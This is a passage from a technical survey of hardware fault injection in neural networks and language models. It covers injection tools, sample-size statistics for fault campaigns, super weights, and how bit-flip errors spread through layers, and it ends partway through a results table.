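LLMFI can read and change any value that passes between the parts of the model that PyTorch exposes, but not the values inside a part. GPU software often fuses several operations into one program for speed, and hooks then cannot access the intermediate results. Chai and colleagues cite fusion, along with optimisations of the key-value cache, as reasons to inject faults into the GPU's instructions instead.

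### Between the layers and the chip: compiler code

LLTFI injects faults into the intermediate code that a compiler produces when it translates a program into machine code. The instructions in this code load a value, multiply two values, calculate an address and so on. *(WiP) LLTFI* (Chan, Agarwal and Pattabiraman, 2021) introduced the tool for programs written in C or C++, TensorFlow and PyTorch, so one injector can serve several frameworks. According to the documentation from DependableSystemsLab, which also maintains TensorFI, a script translates the model into a general intermediate form called MLIR and then into LLVM IR, the language of the widely used LLVM compiler. The script then injects the fault into the LLVM IR.

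LLTFI injects faults into the compiler's intermediate code, so a fault can hit a loop counter or an address calculation, which are neither weights nor activations. Such a fault can crash the run, as it could on real hardware. LLTFI cannot target a particular physical register, because the compiler has not yet assigned values to registers. The instructions also come from LLTFI's own translation of the model and can differ from those in a GPU vendor's hand-tuned library. In tests on ordinary programs, injection into intermediate code estimated silent corruption about as accurately as injection into assembly code, but its crash estimates needed a correction.

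### Changing the GPU's own instructions

NVBitFI, which Tsai, Hari and colleagues (2021) developed at NVIDIA, works on the instructions that the GPU actually executes. It does not need the source code, so it can inject faults into the vendor's closed matrix-multiplication routines. Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues describe its operation in three steps:

1. When the model launches a program on the GPU, NVBitFI intercepts it and inspects each instruction, noting its type and the registers and memory it uses.
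2. It compares each instruction with the fault that the user has specified. When it finds a match, it inserts a small function immediately after that instruction.
3. The GPU runs the altered program. The inserted function overwrites the register that holds the instruction's result, and the computation continues at hardware speed.

For transient faults, the tool can flip one bit, flip two neighbouring bits, write a random value or write zero. For permanent faults, it originally corrupted only instructions of one chosen type. Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues extended this method to registers and whole arithmetic units.

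Chai and colleagues adapted NVBitFI to language models. A first run without faults records the GPU programs that the model launches. The tool then randomly picks one of these programs, an instruction in it, a register that the instruction reads, and a bit in that register. Chai and colleagues added an option to inject several faults per run, with a check at the end that each one occurred. They could also restrict faults to one type of instruction, which layer-level tools cannot do. Faults in instructions that shift bits or calculate addresses were among the most likely to cause a failure, but these instructions are rare in language models. Faults in floating-point additions and matrix multiplications, which are common, were among the least likely. Floating-point instructions as a group still accounted for 59% of the silent corruptions.

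Injecting faults in this much detail takes a lot of computing time. Chai and colleagues spent about 1,750 GPU hours on their main experiments, most of which used 4,000 or 5,000 runs per model. Sun and colleagues had earlier made more than 13 million layer-level injections in less than three times as many hours.

NVBitFI models only faults that begin as a wrong value in a register that an instruction uses, so it cannot place a fault in a scheduler or a cache, or count the flips that hit an idle register and do no harm. The warp-wide error patterns that imitate a scheduler fault must come from another source.

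### Simulating the circuit

A simulator can place a fault in the circuit itself. The circuit is usually described at register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies the chip's registers and the logic between them for every clock cycle. The fault can then be a single wire stuck at 0, and the simulation shows which numbers go wrong. Such simulations are slow. *A Fault Injection Framework for AI Hardware Accelerators* (Pappalardo, Ruospo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of testing 1,000 faults on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, using a network that is tiny by current standards. At one second per simulated run, that would take about 115 days.

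One tool reduces the work by simulating only the part of the computation that contains the fault. It targets a systolic array running LeNet-5, a seven-layer network. The simulator computes one channel of the first layer, the output of one small grid of weights, with a wire stuck at 0 or 1. The tool then passes the result to an ordinary software version of the network, which computes everything else more than 100 times faster than the simulator could.

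At this level, the number of possible faults depends on the wires in the array rather than the number of weights. A 28 × 28 array has 784 processing elements, each with two 16-bit inputs, and every input bit can be stuck at either of two values, which makes 50,176 possible faults. Weights enter this array at the top and pass down from element to element, so a stuck wire near the top corrupts the weight for every element below it. Pappalardo and colleagues found that faults in the upper rows were more likely to make the network's output unacceptable. A tool that works on layers does not represent the array's rows, so someone would have to supply this pattern.

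A permanently damaged element would normally go on corrupting later channels and layers, but because only one channel is simulated, the software computes those correctly. Pappalardo and colleagues note that their experiment therefore represents either a fault that disappears after the first layer or a chip that uses this array for the first layer alone. They designed the array themselves, to be as small as possible for the test, so its failure rates do not apply to a commercial accelerator.

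Simulating the hardware in detail may not be necessary for some faults. Huang, Liu and colleagues compared their tool, MRFI, with Saca-FI, a simulator that models how an accelerator moves and processes data, on the image network VGG-16. With both tools, flips in the high exponent bits caused most of the wrong classifications, and accuracy fell in a similar way as the number of flips grew. The researchers attribute the remaining differences mainly to the order in which the accelerator processes its data, which MRFI ignores. In the single-fault comparison, however, both tools started from a flipped bit in an activation. Their agreement therefore supports MRFI's results for what happens after such a flip, but doesn't show how often a hardware fault begins as such a flip.

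## How many faults must be injected when a few weights matter most

A language model with seven billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion possible single-bit memory faults, one for each bit. Sun and colleagues achieved 1.3 seconds per injection. At that speed, one GPU would need about 4,600 years to try each fault once on a single input. There are 840 billion possible faults that flip two bits of one weight, because 16 bits form 120 pairs. The number of possible computation faults is not fixed, because the model produces new activations for every token of every input.

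Researchers have tested every weight fault only in small networks. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) tested all 17.2 million stuck-at faults in the weights of ResNet-20, an image classifier, in 37 days. MobileNetV2, with 2.2 million weights, has 141 million such faults and took 54 days. A seven-billion-weight model has about 3,000 times as many weights as MobileNetV2. For larger models, experimenters therefore inject a random sample of faults and use it to estimate the overall failure rate. They can check a sampling method against the true failure rates from the two exhaustive runs.

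### The sample size for a single failure rate

Random samples were common long before anyone said how far to trust them. Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, objected that articles never quantified the confidence in their results, and proposed a way to calculate the number of faults to inject:

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2\,\dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible faults, $e$ is the margin of error and $p$ is the probability that a fault causes a failure. The constant $t$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. A failure rate estimated from $n$ random injections has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The formula gives an $n$ large enough that $t$ of these standard deviations fit within the margin of error.

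Nobody knows $p$ in advance, so experimenters usually set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence and a very large $N$, the result is

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.01^2} = 9{,}604$$

The terms with $N$ are the finite-population correction, which lowers the number of injections needed when the sample would be a sizeable share of all faults. In their 2025 study of stuck-at faults, Ruospo and colleagues needed 7,128 injections for a layer with 27,648 possible faults, 9,039 for one with 153,600, and the full 9,604 for one with 302 million.

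The same 9,604 injections are enough for 112 billion possible faults, and at 1.3 seconds each they take about three and a half hours. The size of the model hardly affects the number of injections needed. Dividing the margin of error by ten multiplies that number by a hundred, so a margin of 0.1 points takes about 960,000 injections.

### When failures are rare, or absent

A margin of one point may be too wide to be useful. *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, by Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, gives the example of a failure rate estimated at 0.16% with a margin of five points. The true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5.16%, a range too wide to help someone certify a car.

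Setting $p$ to 0.5 overstates the uncertainty when failures are rare. If the true rate is 0.16%, then 9,604 injections produce about 15 failures, and the actual margin is about 0.08 percentage points, which is still half of the estimate. Measuring such a rate to within a tenth of its value requires about 240,000 injections.

In the iterative method, the experimenter injects a first batch of faults, calculates the margin of error from the observed failure rate, and injects more faults until the margin is small enough. For a margin of 0.01 points at 99% confidence, this took about 66% fewer injections on ResNet-20 and 90% fewer on MobileNetV2 than assuming the worst case, $p = 0.5$. Most of the saving comes from iterating, since an earlier iterative method needed only about 2% more injections than the new one.

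If a batch contains no failures, the usual calculation breaks down. The observed rate is zero, so the formula for the standard deviation also gives zero, as if the experimenter had proved that failures never happen. The rule of three gives a sensible bound instead. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

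$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If n random injections cause no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. After 9,604 injections without a failure, the bound is 0.031%. In a model with 112 billion bits, up to 35 million could still be harmful. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports no failures in 1,000 trials on each of four models fitted with its defence, and cautions that this does not mean zero risk. At the same confidence level, each of those models could still fail in up to 0.3% of such trials.

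### Repeated runs on the same input

All of these formulas assume independent runs, but fault-injection runs often share an input. On multiple-choice tests, Sun and colleagues made 1,000 injections for each of 100 questions, for a total of 100,000 results per test. These results are independent if only those 100 questions matter, because every run draws its own fault. They are not independent as a sample of questions in general, because the model will answer wrongly in many of the 1,000 runs on a question where it barely prefers the right answer, and in very few of the runs on an easy question.

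Survey statisticians handle this with a correlation $\rho$ between two results from the same group. With $m$ runs on each of $k$ inputs, the equivalent number of independent runs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k\,m}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}$$

Even a correlation of 0.01 between runs on the same question would make 100,000 runs equivalent to about 9,100 independent ones. Further injections on the same 100 questions could never raise this above 10,000, so going higher would require more questions.

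The same problem arises when an experimenter tests one fault on many inputs. *DEAR-CNN* (Bellarmino, Bosio and colleagues, 2025) injected 16,640 weight faults into each of several image networks and ran each fault on 10,000 images, for a total of 166 million classifications per network. In ResNet-18, trained on small photographs from ten classes, 2.46% of the classifications were wrong. Only 826 faults caused these errors, each on about 5,000 images on average. A margin of error based on a sample size of 166 million would be far too narrow, because most of the variation comes from differences among the 16,640 faults.

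When a study tests few inputs, its result can depend heavily on which ones it includes. In their 2025 study, Ruospo and colleagues used only seven images for YOLO, an object detector, so that they could inject more faults. One image, of several overlapping horses, produced noticeably more harmful outcomes than the others, and a faulty network detected a single sheep in it.

### Sampling by bit and layer

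A sample of 9,604 faults from the whole network estimates only the failure rate of a randomly chosen fault. Many researchers also want to know, for example, which layer or bit position is most vulnerable. According to Ruospo and colleagues, many studies used samples too small to answer such questions. For ResNet-20, the formula gives 16,625 injections at 99% confidence, but only about 27 of them land in the small first layer, which leaves a margin of error of up to 25 percentage points for that layer.

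The remedy is stratified sampling: one divides the faults into groups, called strata, samples each group separately and combines the results. Reliability engineers have used it for decades. Cukier and colleagues (1999), in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*, applied it to estimates of how many faults a protection catches. If stratum $h$ contains a share $W_h$ of all faults, and a share $\hat p_h$ of the injections there cause failures, the overall estimate is

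$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h$$

When the results from each layer are combined, layer $h$ must be weighted by $W_h$, its share of the network's possible faults. The first layer of ResNet-20 has 0.16% of the possible faults, but a sample that gives every layer a margin of error of one percentage point puts 3.4% of its injections there. A plain average over all runs would therefore give that layer about 21 times too much weight.

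Stratifying also saves injections when one bit position causes nearly all the failures. Suppose a model has 16-bit weights. Flipping the top exponent bit causes a failure 40% of the time, and flipping any of the other 15 bits causes one 0.1% of the time. The overall failure rate is then

$$\frac{0.4 + 15 \times 0.001}{16} = 2.6\%$$

and the top bit accounts for 96% of it. With 1,600 injections at random, only about 100 hit the top bit, and the estimate has a margin of 0.78 points at 95% confidence. If the experimenter instead puts 850 injections on the top bit and 50 on each of the others, the margin shrinks to 0.30 points. Plain random sampling would need about 11,000 injections to match that.

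The saving depends on the other 15 bits being harmless. In this example, the 750 injections on them will most likely produce one failure or none. If they produce none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.4% on the failure rate for those bits, which is four times the true value.

Harmful faults can be even more concentrated in real networks. In the 2025 tests on YOLO and a small digit classifier, all the faults that Ruospo and colleagues classed as unsafe were in exponent bits. Some bits and layers are much more sensitive than others because of how errors spread through the network.

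### Using the weights to plan the sample

Estimating a separate rate for every bit position in every layer, each with a one-point margin of error, takes many more injections. A language model with 32 blocks, seven linear layers per block and 16 bits per weight has 3,584 combinations of layer and bit position. At 9,604 injections for each combination, the total is 34 million injections, or about 12,400 GPU hours at 1.3 seconds per injection.

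In their 2023 study, Ruospo and colleagues reduce this number by analyzing the trained weights first. For each bit position, they calculate how much a flip changes a weight on average, accounting for how often the bit is 0 or 1. They scale the result to between 0 and 0.5 and use it as $p$ in the sample-size formula. The low mantissa bits get a $p$ near zero and therefore few injections. They call this data-aware sampling and compared it with three other plans, all designed for a one-point margin at 99% confidence. The error margins in the table are averages over the network's layers, in percentage points.

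| Sampling plan | ResNet-20: injections | ResNet-20: error margin | MobileNetV2: injections | MobileNetV2: error margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 16,625 | 1.57 | 16,639 | 3.28 |
| Each layer | 307,650 | 0.19 | 838,988 | 0.01 |
| Each bit in each layer, $p = 0.5$ | 4,885,760 | 0.06 | 14,894,400 | 0.001 |
| Each bit in each layer, data-aware | 207,837 | 0.08 | 778,951 | 0.008 |

The whole-network sample missed the target for individual layers in both networks. Data-aware sampling met it with 1.21% of all possible faults in ResNet-20 and 0.55% in MobileNetV2. On MobileNetV2, data-aware sampling needed nearly as many injections as the layer-by-layer plan, but it also gives results for individual bits.

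Data-aware sampling assumes that a larger change in a weight is more likely to cause a failure. The exhaustive runs support this for two small image networks with 32-bit weights. Where the assumption is wrong, the plan will put too few injections on a dangerous bit, and the calculated margin of error will not reflect this.

Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, also stratify by the value of the number. As the BF16 examples showed, flipping the same exponent bit can make one number enormous and shrink another. Their method works in four steps:

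1. It records how often each value occurs in a layer.
2. For each bit position, a regression tree (a method that repeatedly splits data in two) divides the values into ranges within which a flip has a similar numerical effect. There are at most about 15 ranges.
3. It gives each range a risk score $r$ between 0 and 1, based on the average size of the change, and makes the number of injections proportional to $W\sqrt{r(1-r)}$, where $W$ is the share of values in that range.
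4. After the injections, it weights each range's failure rate by $W$.

The square root is largest at $r = 0.5$, so the method assigns most injections to common values whose flips have an uncertain outcome. It needed up to 72.1 times fewer injections than the data-aware plan, with average reductions of 44.9 times for activations and 11.2 times for weights. On ResNet8, which is small enough that Bires and colleagues could inject every activation fault on 5,000 inputs, its estimates were closer to the true values than the data-aware plan's. The larger networks had no exhaustive run for comparison. The risk scores, like the data-aware $p$, are based only on the numerical change a flip causes.

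### Fewer test images

If each fault has to run on a whole test set, the total time depends on the number of images as well as the number of faults. At one millisecond per image, 16,640 faults and 10,000 images take 1.93 days. Bellarmino and colleagues therefore rank the images by how difficult they are for the fault-free network to classify, and test the faults on the hardest ones first. One of their measures of difficulty is the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer.

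Finding every fault that changes at least one classification required nearly the whole test set when the images were in random order. Putting the hard images first revealed these faults much sooner, and the easy images at the end of the ranking added almost none. A fault that only slightly disturbs the network is most likely to change the answer on images where the network was already close to choosing another class.

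The shortcut counts faults that change the classification of at least one image, and the share of such faults can be much higher than the average failure rate. For LeNet, a small classifier tested on the same photographs, 7.0% of the faults changed at least one classification, but only 0.34% of all classifications went wrong. Running only the hard images and reporting the share of wrong answers would therefore greatly overstate how often a typical image is misclassified.

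### Rare collapses in a small language model

Sampling works well for estimating an average but badly when a tiny number of bits can ruin the model, and language models appear to have such bits. Liu and Chen tested OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, with its linear-layer weights stored as 8-bit integers. In each trial they flipped each bit of those weights with a probability of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and measured perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts a text. They counted any perplexity above 100 as a collapse. At 100, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.

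The model collapsed in 26 of 500 random trials, or 5.2%, with a 95% interval of about 3.6% to 7.5%. Perplexity reached 6,442 in the worst trial but stayed near the normal value in most. The model has about 85 million weights in its linear layers, so each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits at once, and the 5.2% is not the risk from a single flipped bit. The model withstood that many flips in most trials, which is strong evidence of redundancy.

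Liu and Chen then took representative collapsed trials and replayed their flips one at a time. Some flips reproduced the collapse on their own. In the cases they traced, the damaged weights all multiplied the same unusually large activation.

These results allow a rough estimate of how many such bits there are. Suppose that a trial collapses whenever it flips at least one of $K$ critical bits, and never otherwise. Then

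$$1 - (1 - 0.0003)^K = 0.052$$

which gives a $K$ of about 180, out of 680 million bits. A single random flip would hit one of them about once in 3.8 million tries, so a campaign of 9,604 single flips would have about a 1 in 400 chance of finding even one. The estimate is crude, because some collapses may have needed several flips together. But it shows how a standard campaign could report no failures in a model that one bit can destroy.

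Larger models did not behave more uniformly. In 1,000 trials per model at the same error rate, Qwen2.5-0.5B collapsed twice, Llama-3.2-1B once, Llama-2-7B once and Qwen2.5-7B 34 times. Each trial flipped between 15 and 16 million bits in both 7B models, so neither size nor the number of flips can explain the difference between them. The difference between one collapse and two could easily be chance.

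### Single weights that ruin a model

Researchers working on model compression had already found that some weights matter far more than others. Cui and Wang (2024), in *Cherry on Top*, reported that a small subset of parameters has a disproportionate influence on a language model, while the vast majority have very little. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single weight, which they call a super weight, can increase perplexity a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Apple, where the work was done, reports in a summary titled *The Super Weight* that removing thousands of other unusually large weights from Llama-7B does little harm, even when they are larger than the super weight.

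Removing a weight means setting it to zero, which is not quite the same as flipping one of its bits. But flipping any of four exponent bits in a BF16 weight between 0.5 and 1 divides it by at least 256, which nearly removes it. These flips would be harmless in most weights, where the danger comes from the flip that makes the number enormous, but in a super weight they are dangerous too.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the removal experiment on ten models. In five of them, zeroing between one and six weights that Yu and colleagues had identified raised perplexity by orders of magnitude every time. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000, and accuracy on a test of four-choice science questions fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In the larger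 OLMo-7B, perplexity rose just as sharply, but accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model that can no longer write may still rank four answers fairly well, so multiple-choice tests can hide this kind of damage.

In the other five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights they found, and accuracy changed by less than half a point. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but their evidence is limited because they picked these weights by size alone, and Apple had already reported that size is a poor guide to which weights are super weights. The five models may have super weights elsewhere, or they may have none.

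Mixture-of-experts models can also depend heavily on a small share of their weights, even though each token uses only some of them. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed whole experts, the sub-networks among which such a model chooses. Removing 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B cut its score on grade-school mathematics from 89.6% to 42.4%. Removing 10 of 15,677 in DeepSeek-R1 cut its average score on five reasoning tests from 75.6% to 1.8%. Removing randomly chosen experts instead barely changed the average scores.

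An expert contains too many weights for a single bit flip to remove it. In a Ceramic AI blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for individual super weights in four mixture-of-experts models. Only a Qwen3 model stopped producing coherent text when he zeroed the suspected weights, and these weights were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. Wesel suggests that training which spreads work evenly among experts prevents super weights from forming, and that Qwen3 balances the work more loosely. He did not test this explanation, and four models are too few to show how common exceptions like Qwen3 are.

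Redundancy protects large models against most random faults, but it does not protect every weight equally. Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion weights, has six known super weights. If each weight is stored in 16 bits, the super weights occupy 96 of the model's 61 billion bits, and a random flip hits one of them about once in 630 million times. They therefore add almost nothing to the average failure rate, and an operator worried about occasional cosmic rays can largely ignore them. However, they determine the worst case, which no random sample of practical size will find. Stratifying the sample by bit, layer and value is not designed to find them either, because a super weight can share all three with thousands of harmless weights.

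The gap between the average and the worst case matters most for security. Deliberately chosen bit flips do far more harm than the same number of random ones, so a low failure rate under random fault injection does not measure how well a model would withstand an attacker.

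## How an injected error spreads or dies out inside the network

An error in one value inside a network can spread to thousands of others within two layers, or it can disappear before it meaningfully changes the output. How it spreads depends first on whether the fault hit a weight or an activation.

### One error through two matrix products

A language model processes all the tokens of a prompt together. Each linear layer takes a matrix with one row per token and multiplies it by a matrix of weights. Take three tokens with two activations each, in a matrix $X$, and two layers with weights $A$ and $B$:

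$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Without a fault, the two layers produce

$$XA=\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\4&2\\4&4\end{pmatrix}\qquad XAB=\begin{pmatrix}7&10\\6&10\\8&12\end{pmatrix}$$

Now suppose that a memory fault changes the top-left weight of $A$ from 1 to 101. The outputs become

$$\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{103}&4\\\mathbf{304}&2\\\mathbf{204}&4\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{107}&\mathbf{210}\\\mathbf{306}&\mathbf{610}\\\mathbf{208}&\mathbf{412}\end{pmatrix}$$

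The layer applies the damaged weight to every token, so the whole first column of its output is wrong. The next layer uses that column to compute every number in its own output, so all of those numbers are wrong too.

A computation fault leaves $A$ intact but corrupts one result. If the 3 in the top-left corner of $XA$ becomes 103, the outputs are

$$\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{103}&4\\4&2\\4&4\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{107}&\mathbf{210}\\6&10\\8&12\end{pmatrix}$$

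The error spreads along the first token's row and leaves the other two tokens alone.

Sun and colleagues recorded both patterns in a real model. They flipped the top bit of either a weight or an activation in a block's up-projection, the layer that widens each token's list of activations before the down-projection narrows it again. The flipped weight corrupted a column of the up-projection's output and then the entire output of the down-projection. The flipped activation corrupted one row, and the next normalisation layer suppressed the error.

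A linear layer processes each token's row separately, but attention combines information from a token's row with information from the rows before it. An error in one row can therefore spread to later tokens in the next block, but not to earlier ones. When the model generates its answer, each pass processes only one new row, so a damaged weight corrupts only one number in its layer's output, in every pass.

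### An upper limit on the damage

One can bound how far an error grows without running the network. Define the gain $g_k$ of layer $k$ as the largest factor by which the layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs. If a fault creates an initial change $\delta_0$, the change in the output satisfies

$$\|\delta_{\text{out}}\|\le\|\delta_0\|\prod_k g_k$$

where the product runs over the layers after the fault. With gains of 2, 3 and 0.5, an initial change of 0.1 can grow to at most 0.3.

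El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, proved a bound of this type by treating the network as a distributed system whose neurons fail independently. In their bound, the gain of a layer is $K N w_m$, where $K$ is the steepest slope of the activation function (the non-linear function applied to the weighted sum), $N$ is the number of working neurons in the layer, and $w_m$ is the largest weight. They also proved that no network can tolerate even one faulty neuron if the value it sends is unbounded. Flipping the top exponent bit of a BF16 value comes close to that condition.

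The bound is tight because one can construct a case that reaches it. That requires every weight on the error's path to have the maximum size, all contributions to have the same sign, and every activation function to be at its steepest point. Trained networks do not meet these conditions. If a layer adds up 4,096 errors of equal size with unrelated signs, most of them cancel, and the sum is typically about $\sqrt{4096}=64$ times one error. The bound allows for 4,096 times, so it is about 64 times too high. Over ten such layers in succession, it is too high by a factor of $64^{10}$, or about $10^{18}$.

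*On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) acknowledges that such a bound can look too pessimistic for the average case. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) considers small random failures instead of the worst case. Both papers concern neurons that stop sending anything, which is a much milder fault than sending a number with 39 digits.

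The bound also tends to be wrong about which layers' faults do the most harm. If the gains exceed 1, the bound is largest for faults in early layers, because their errors are multiplied more times. Experimenters usually find that faults in late layers do more harm, because an early error passes through more of the operations that remove errors.

### What removes an error and what enlarges it

Activation functions remove some errors completely. ReLU, the usual choice in image classifiers, replaces every negative number with zero. If a fault turns −2 into −2,000, the output is still zero, but if it turns 2 into 2,000, ReLU lets the error through. The sigmoid, an older function, limits both positive and negative errors because its output always lies between 0 and 1. Many image networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small patch and so discards a corrupted number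 unless it is the largest.

Normalisation limits an error's size. Language models rescale each token's activations before every attention layer and every pair of up- and down-projections. Leaving out a learned multiplier, a common version is

$$\hat x_i=\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n x_j^2}}$$

If a token has the activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and a fault changes the first to 1,000, normalisation turns the list into roughly (2, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002). For a list of $n$ numbers, no output can exceed $\sqrt n$, which is 64 when $n$ is 4,096, so the error cannot grow without limit. However, the three correct values have shrunk almost to zero, so a token can have activations of ordinary size after normalisation and still have lost most of its information. In the computation-fault trace that Sun and colleagues describe as masked, the intact rows of the other tokens probably matter as much as the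 rescaling.

A residual path adds a block's input $x$ to the block's result $F(x)$, so the next block receives $x+F(x)$. If $F(x)$ is slightly wrong, the correct $x$ still dominates the sum. But if a large error enters $x$, the path carries it from block to block, and no later step is designed to subtract it.

Rounding removes small errors. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even numbers. If a small fault changes a sum from 300 to 300.5, the result rounds back to 300. Choosing the next token has a similar effect. The model picks the token with the highest score, so an error that shifts the scores without changing which one is highest leaves the text unchanged.

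An error of $\Delta W$ in a weight changes the output by $x_j\,\Delta W$, where $x_j$ is the activation that the weight multiplies. The same flip can therefore be harmless when the activation is 0.01 and serious when it is 1,000. Attention can magnify an error further because it passes its scores through an exponential function. Raising one token's score by 10 multiplies its influence, relative to the other tokens, by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

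### Early measurements on image classifiers

*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) simulated an accelerator running four image classifiers. It injected 3,000 single-bit faults into each latch of the arithmetic units and counted a failure whenever the top-ranked class changed. In AlexNet, ReLU and pooling masked 84% of the faults on average before they reached the last layer. About 5.5% of the errors that reached that layer changed the top-ranked class.

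The size of an error mattered more than the number of activations it reached. In AlexNet with 16-bit floating point, 80% of the wrong values that led to a changed classification lay outside the layer's normal range, compared with 9.67% of those that did no harm. The range of the number format also had a large effect. Li and colleagues compared two 32-bit fixed-point formats that differ only in the position of the binary point, one representing numbers up to about two million and the other up to 32. AlexNet failed 240 times as often with the wider range.

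The effect of normalisation was visible in the failure rates of individual layers. Faults in the first two layers of AlexNet and CaffeNet, which are followed by normalisation, rarely changed the answer. In NiN, which has no normalisation, the failure rate was about the same in every layer. The last layers of AlexNet, CaffeNet and ConvNet were more fragile because they connect every activation to every output and directly determine the ranking of the classes.

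*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) collected estimates from several follow-up studies of image networks. The probability that an injected error reached the output ranged from about 0.09% to 1.6%, although the studies used different fault models and number formats. The group's follow-up tool, BinFI, relies on the fact that larger errors usually do more harm. If flipping one bit changes the answer, flipping a higher bit generally does too, so the tool can use binary search to find the boundary between harmless and harmful bits instead of testing every bit. It identified 99.56% of the bits that could change a safety-critical output.

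### How much a random fault costs a language model

Language models add complications that image classifiers lack, such as attention and token-by-token output. In 2023, Agarwal, Chan and Pattabiraman tested models with 38.9 to 222.9 million parameters on ten inputs per dataset and concluded that language models are quite resilient to transient faults. They used LLTFI, the compiler-level injector that Agarwal applies to faults in ordinary processors (CPUs) in *Resilience assessment of machine learning applications under hardware faults*.

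Sun and colleagues re-examined that conclusion on models closer in size to commercial ones. They made more than 13 million injections into general-purpose models with seven or eight billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, and into models specialised in translation and summarisation. Their nine datasets covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics, translation, summarisation and question answering. Performance fell by an average of 2.28% relative to fault-free runs. The largest fall was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B solving grade-school mathematics problems (the GSM8K dataset) under memory faults.

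An average loss of 2.28% is largely consistent with the word "resilient", since every run contained a fault. The disagreement is about the difference between task types, which the average hides. Losses were about 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks and 3.2% on tasks that require the model to write. A multiple-choice question gives the model only a few options to rank, and a small disturbance often leaves the right one ranked first. Written answers are more vulnerable because one wrong token can affect all the later ones.

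Small models, few inputs and a different injection level are likely reasons for the more favourable conclusion that Agarwal and colleagues reached in 2023, but nobody has repeated both experiments on the same model. The difference in scoring does not explain it, because they used word-for-word matching, which counts harmless rewordings as failures, as well as a measure of similarity in meaning.

Huang and colleagues used their injector LLMFI to test Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B on 13 tasks, injecting ten single-bit faults per question in each setting. The largest average losses were about four percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and five on written ones. The five-point loss was on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where accuracy fell from 42.43% to 37.43%. This is a relative fall of 11.8%, which is the figure to compare with Sun and colleagues' 13.09%.

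Some of the tasks show little about how faults affect accuracy because the models did badly on them even without a fault. On multilingual questions in languages such as Estonian and Haitian Creole, accuracy was already close to guessing, so faults could not lower it much. Faults could still have visible effects. For example, DeepSeek sometimes switched from English to Chinese, which are the two main languages in its training data.

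### Distorted answers and subtly wrong ones

Sun and colleagues divided wrong answers into two groups. Distorted answers contain repeated or meaningless tokens, which a reader would notice. Subtly wrong answers read normally but contain a mistake. In one example, a fault changed a plus sign to a minus sign in the second step of a calculation, and the model carried the mistake through to its final answer.

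On GSM8K, memory faults distorted 13.28% of outputs, compared with 0.89% to 1.21% for computation faults. In Falcon3-7B, computation faults distorted fewer than 0.1% of outputs. Subtly wrong answers were more common than distorted text, except in Qwen2.5-7B under memory faults. The columns and rows of the small example suggest why memory faults distort text more often. A damaged weight disturbs every token in every pass and can garble the whole text, whereas a damaged activation more often changes a single word.

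Sun and colleagues may overcount subtly wrong answers, because they score against an answer key and so can include mistakes the model would have made without a fault. Their breakdown by bit position fits this. Flips in mantissa bits never caused distorted text, but even flips in the lowest mantissa bit appear among the subtly wrong answers. Such a tiny change could occasionally make the model pick the other of two nearly tied tokens, but scoring against an answer key can't distinguish that from a mistake the model would have made anyway.

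### Memory and computation faults at different moments

Sun and colleagues found that memory faults were consistently more harmful than computation faults, even when they flipped two bits in both cases. Huang and colleagues found an exception. The table gives accuracy in per cent for faults in the prefill pass, the first-token pass and later decode steps, averaged over their three models. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions.

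| Moment of the fault | BoolQ: computation fault | BoolQ: memory fault | HumanEval: computation fault | HumanEval: memory fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 83.71 | 83.71 | 42.43 | 42.43 |
| Prefill | 82.81 | 82.05 | 40.18 | 38.23 |
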